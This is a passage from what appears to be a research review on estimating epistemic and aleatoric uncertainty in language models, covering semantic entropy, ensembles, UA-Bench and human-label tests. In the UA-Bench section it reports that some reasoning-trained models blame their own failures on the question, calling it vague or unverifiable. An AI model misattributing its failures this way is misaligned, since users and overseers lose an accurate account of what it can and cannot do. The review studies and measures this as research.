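Tomov and colleagues built the first language-model question sets with an estimated true answer distribution for each question. They also proved that when a question has one right answer, high semantic entropy guarantees a large error, and low entropy makes a large error unlikely if the model is good on average.

The same reasoning covers ensembles, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction. With two possible answers and a mutual information of 0.5 nats, that entropy is at least 0.5 nats. Neither answer can then have a probability above 0.80, so the error is at least $-\log 0.80=0.22$ nats. When mutual information is low, a large error is unlikely if the members are accurate. Accurate members are nearly certain of the right answer, so their own entropies are close to zero and the mutual information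 nearly equals the entropy of the average prediction.

To test what happens when a question has several right answers, Tomov and colleagues estimated how common each answer is by counting English Wikipedia passages that contain the question's keywords and that answer. They used a language model to check that each passage states the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions.

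The tests covered the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion). The table gives the probability that a method correctly picks which of two questions has the larger true error, so 0.5 is chance. Each range covers all six models.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
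| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Ensemble of the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The ensemble was among the best methods on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA\*. It had only three members, each from a different company, so it only roughly approximates a posterior. Linear probes did worst on TriviaQA but slightly better than most other methods on MAQA\*. Scores on AmbigQA\* are higher partly because many of its questions have one dominant answer. Performance fell steadily as questions became more ambiguous, and many methods did worse than chance on the most ambiguous ones.

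Larger models made semantic entropy better on questions with one right answer and worse on MAQA\*:

| Gemma 3 model | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Tomov and colleagues explain that small models often haven't learned any of the right answers, so their answers vary mainly because they are guesses. Larger models have learned more of the right answers, and more of the variation in their answers reflects real ambiguity. If this trend continues, semantic entropy will become less useful for ambiguous questions as models improve.

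### Are text counts a fair truth?

Tomov and colleagues argue that an ideal model with unlimited training text would reproduce the frequencies in that text. They estimated these frequencies from Wikipedia because developers don't publish their training data. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions and similar scores for Gemma 3. When they allowed for errors in the counts, the methods did slightly worse. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that real language models approach these frequencies.

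A bigger concern is that the counts measure how often text mentions a fact, which may differ from how often people give it as an answer. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, the counts are 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or 67% and 33%. If people answered "Elsa" 95% of the time, a model that imitated them perfectly would get an error of 0.39 nats.

There is even less reason to expect chat models to match the counts, since their training rewards good answers rather than typical ones. A chat model may always recommend the same diabetes drug even though it has learned about the alternatives. Its measured error would then be large but would not reflect gaps in what it has learned. The size of that error also depends on the researchers' arbitrary choice to assign a probability of 1% to any right answer that the model never gives in 30 attempts. A model that always answers "heat" to the fire question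 has an error of about 1.9 nats under this rule, but 3.4 nats if the minimum is 0.1%.

The objection about chat models doesn't apply to base models, which are trained only to predict text, and semantic entropy did just as badly with them on MAQA\*. The main result is therefore probably right, although the exact scores could change if the true answer distribution came from a different source.

### Training the two estimates separately

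Most methods calculate both kinds of uncertainty from the same predictions. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) instead trained two outputs on top of a small, frozen language model. One learned to predict how ambiguous an input is, using data such as disagreement between annotators, and the other learned to predict the size of the model's errors. The two outputs shared no trainable weights, and a penalty discouraged correlation between them.

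On five text datasets, the correlation between the estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. The penalty accounted for part of this difference, since the correlation on restaurant reviews was 0.12 to 0.23 without it. The table below shows the results on MAQA\*, with the AUC for detecting wrong answers in the last two columns.

| Method | Correlation between estimates | Correlation of aleatoric estimate with true entropy | AUC, least ambiguous questions | AUC, most ambiguous questions |
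|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Ensemble | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Separate outputs | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Separate training clearly helped on ambiguous questions, though it did not remove the drop in performance. The comparison favours separate training, because the other methods had no training data about ambiguity.

The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random number would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric estimate. The epistemic output's training target is also questionable, because it is based on the difference between a predicted probability and a single label. If the label is 50/50 and the model predicts 0.5, that difference is always 0.5, even though the prediction is correct. If the label is always 1 and the model predicts 0.9, the difference is only 0.1, even though the prediction could still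 improve. Multiplying the errors on two independent labels, as Johnson and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

### Asking models why they are uncertain

A language model can also be asked to label whether its uncertainty comes from the question or from its own lack of knowledge. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with UA-Bench, a set of more than 3,500 questions. Some have no single answer because they are subjective or lack necessary information. Others have one answer but are hard to get right without tools, such as olympiad mathematics problems and questions that normally need a web search. The model has to answer the question, label it as flawed, or label the answer as beyond the model's abilities.

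Ren and colleagues gave 18 models an *F1 score* for each kind of uncertainty. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of relevant cases that the model labels correctly and the share of its labels that are correct, with the second share adjusted for the number of questions of each kind. For uncertainty due to the model's own limits, the relevant cases are the answerable questions that it failed to answer correctly.

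| Model | Question at fault, knowledge | Own limits, knowledge | Question at fault, reasoning | Own limits, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, with thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

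A model that attributed every failure to the question would score 66.7 for "question at fault" and 0 for "own limits", so many of the scores around 70 are only slightly better than no discrimination. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B answered 80% of the answerable reasoning questions correctly but never correctly attributed a failure to its own limits. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning leads a model to treat questions as solvable, so when it finds no solution, it attributes the failure to the question. In one case, models that couldn't identify which joke someone had removed from a Wikipedia page called the question vague or unverifiable.

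The scores for "own limits" are hard to compare between models because each model fails on different questions. They also fall whenever a model confidently gives a wrong answer, so a low score can come from overconfidence as well as from wrongly attributing uncertainty to the question.

Ren and colleagues reduced the problem with reinforcement learning on 5,000 examples. They rewrote mathematics problems to make them either much too hard or impossible to solve because information was missing. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer or correct label, lost 1 point for a wrong answer, and received 0 for admitting its own limits on an ordinary problem. If the model has a probability $p$ of solving an ordinary problem, an attempt earns $2p-1$ points on average, so the model should try only if $p$ is above one half.

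The average of the two F1 scores for Qwen3-8B rose from 33.0 to 63.5 on reasoning and from 48.2 to 62.7 on knowledge questions, with no loss of accuracy. The gain on knowledge questions is encouraging because all the training was on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning on answerable problems lowered a smaller model's average on reasoning from 45.9 to 17.3.

UA-Bench doesn't measure how much uncertainty of each kind a model has, and Ren and colleagues deliberately use different categories from epistemic and aleatoric. For example, a mathematics problem with a missing number isn't random. But the benchmark's distinction is useful to a chatbot, which should ask the user when the question lacks information and look for an answer when the chatbot lacks knowledge.

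The models in UA-Bench are at least a generation behind the best models of late 2026, and tests of newer models cover less of the problem. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) includes GPT-5.4-mini, but tests only whether a method can detect ambiguous questions.

### Which tests resemble imitating a human?

In tests on both images and simulated data, detecting unfamiliar inputs was an unreliable substitute for measuring epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues trained methods on white wines and used the methods' epistemic estimates to detect red ones. The methods' ranking on this task closely matched their ranking by how well they tracked the true uncertainty. But when they compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the two rankings no longer matched. Ensembles then detected red wine best,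 although SNGP had tracked the true uncertainty of white wines far better than ensembles had.

Ensembles did well in the tests on photographs and medical scans but no better than chance on MAQA\*. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the image ensembles were copies of one network trained on the task, while the language ensemble combined three unrelated models.

Tests with many human labels are the closest to imitation, because the target is how people choose. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) applies the idea to a frontier language model that stands in for a group of experts. A small regression, trained on labels already collected, estimates how far to trust the model's prediction on each item. The paper checks the method on dice whose bias and disagreement are known, then on ChaosNLI, where people disagree about whether one sentence follows from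 another. On ChaosNLI, asking humans to label the items with the most epistemic uncertainty made better use of a limited number of labels than choosing items by total uncertainty, but did no better than a simple rule based on counts.

Most of these tests check only whether a method ranks inputs correctly. A querying imitator with a fixed threshold also needs the error estimates to be the right size. If every estimate were a quarter of the true error, the ranking would be perfect, but an imitator set to query at an estimated error of 0.05 would not query until the true error reached 0.2. The ensemble on CIFAR-10H underestimated its error by almost a factor of four, while the network trained on pairs of human labels was nearly exact.

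The tests with human labels, like training on pairs, show little about how well a model knows a particular person, or about unusual situations that an imitator's own actions create.
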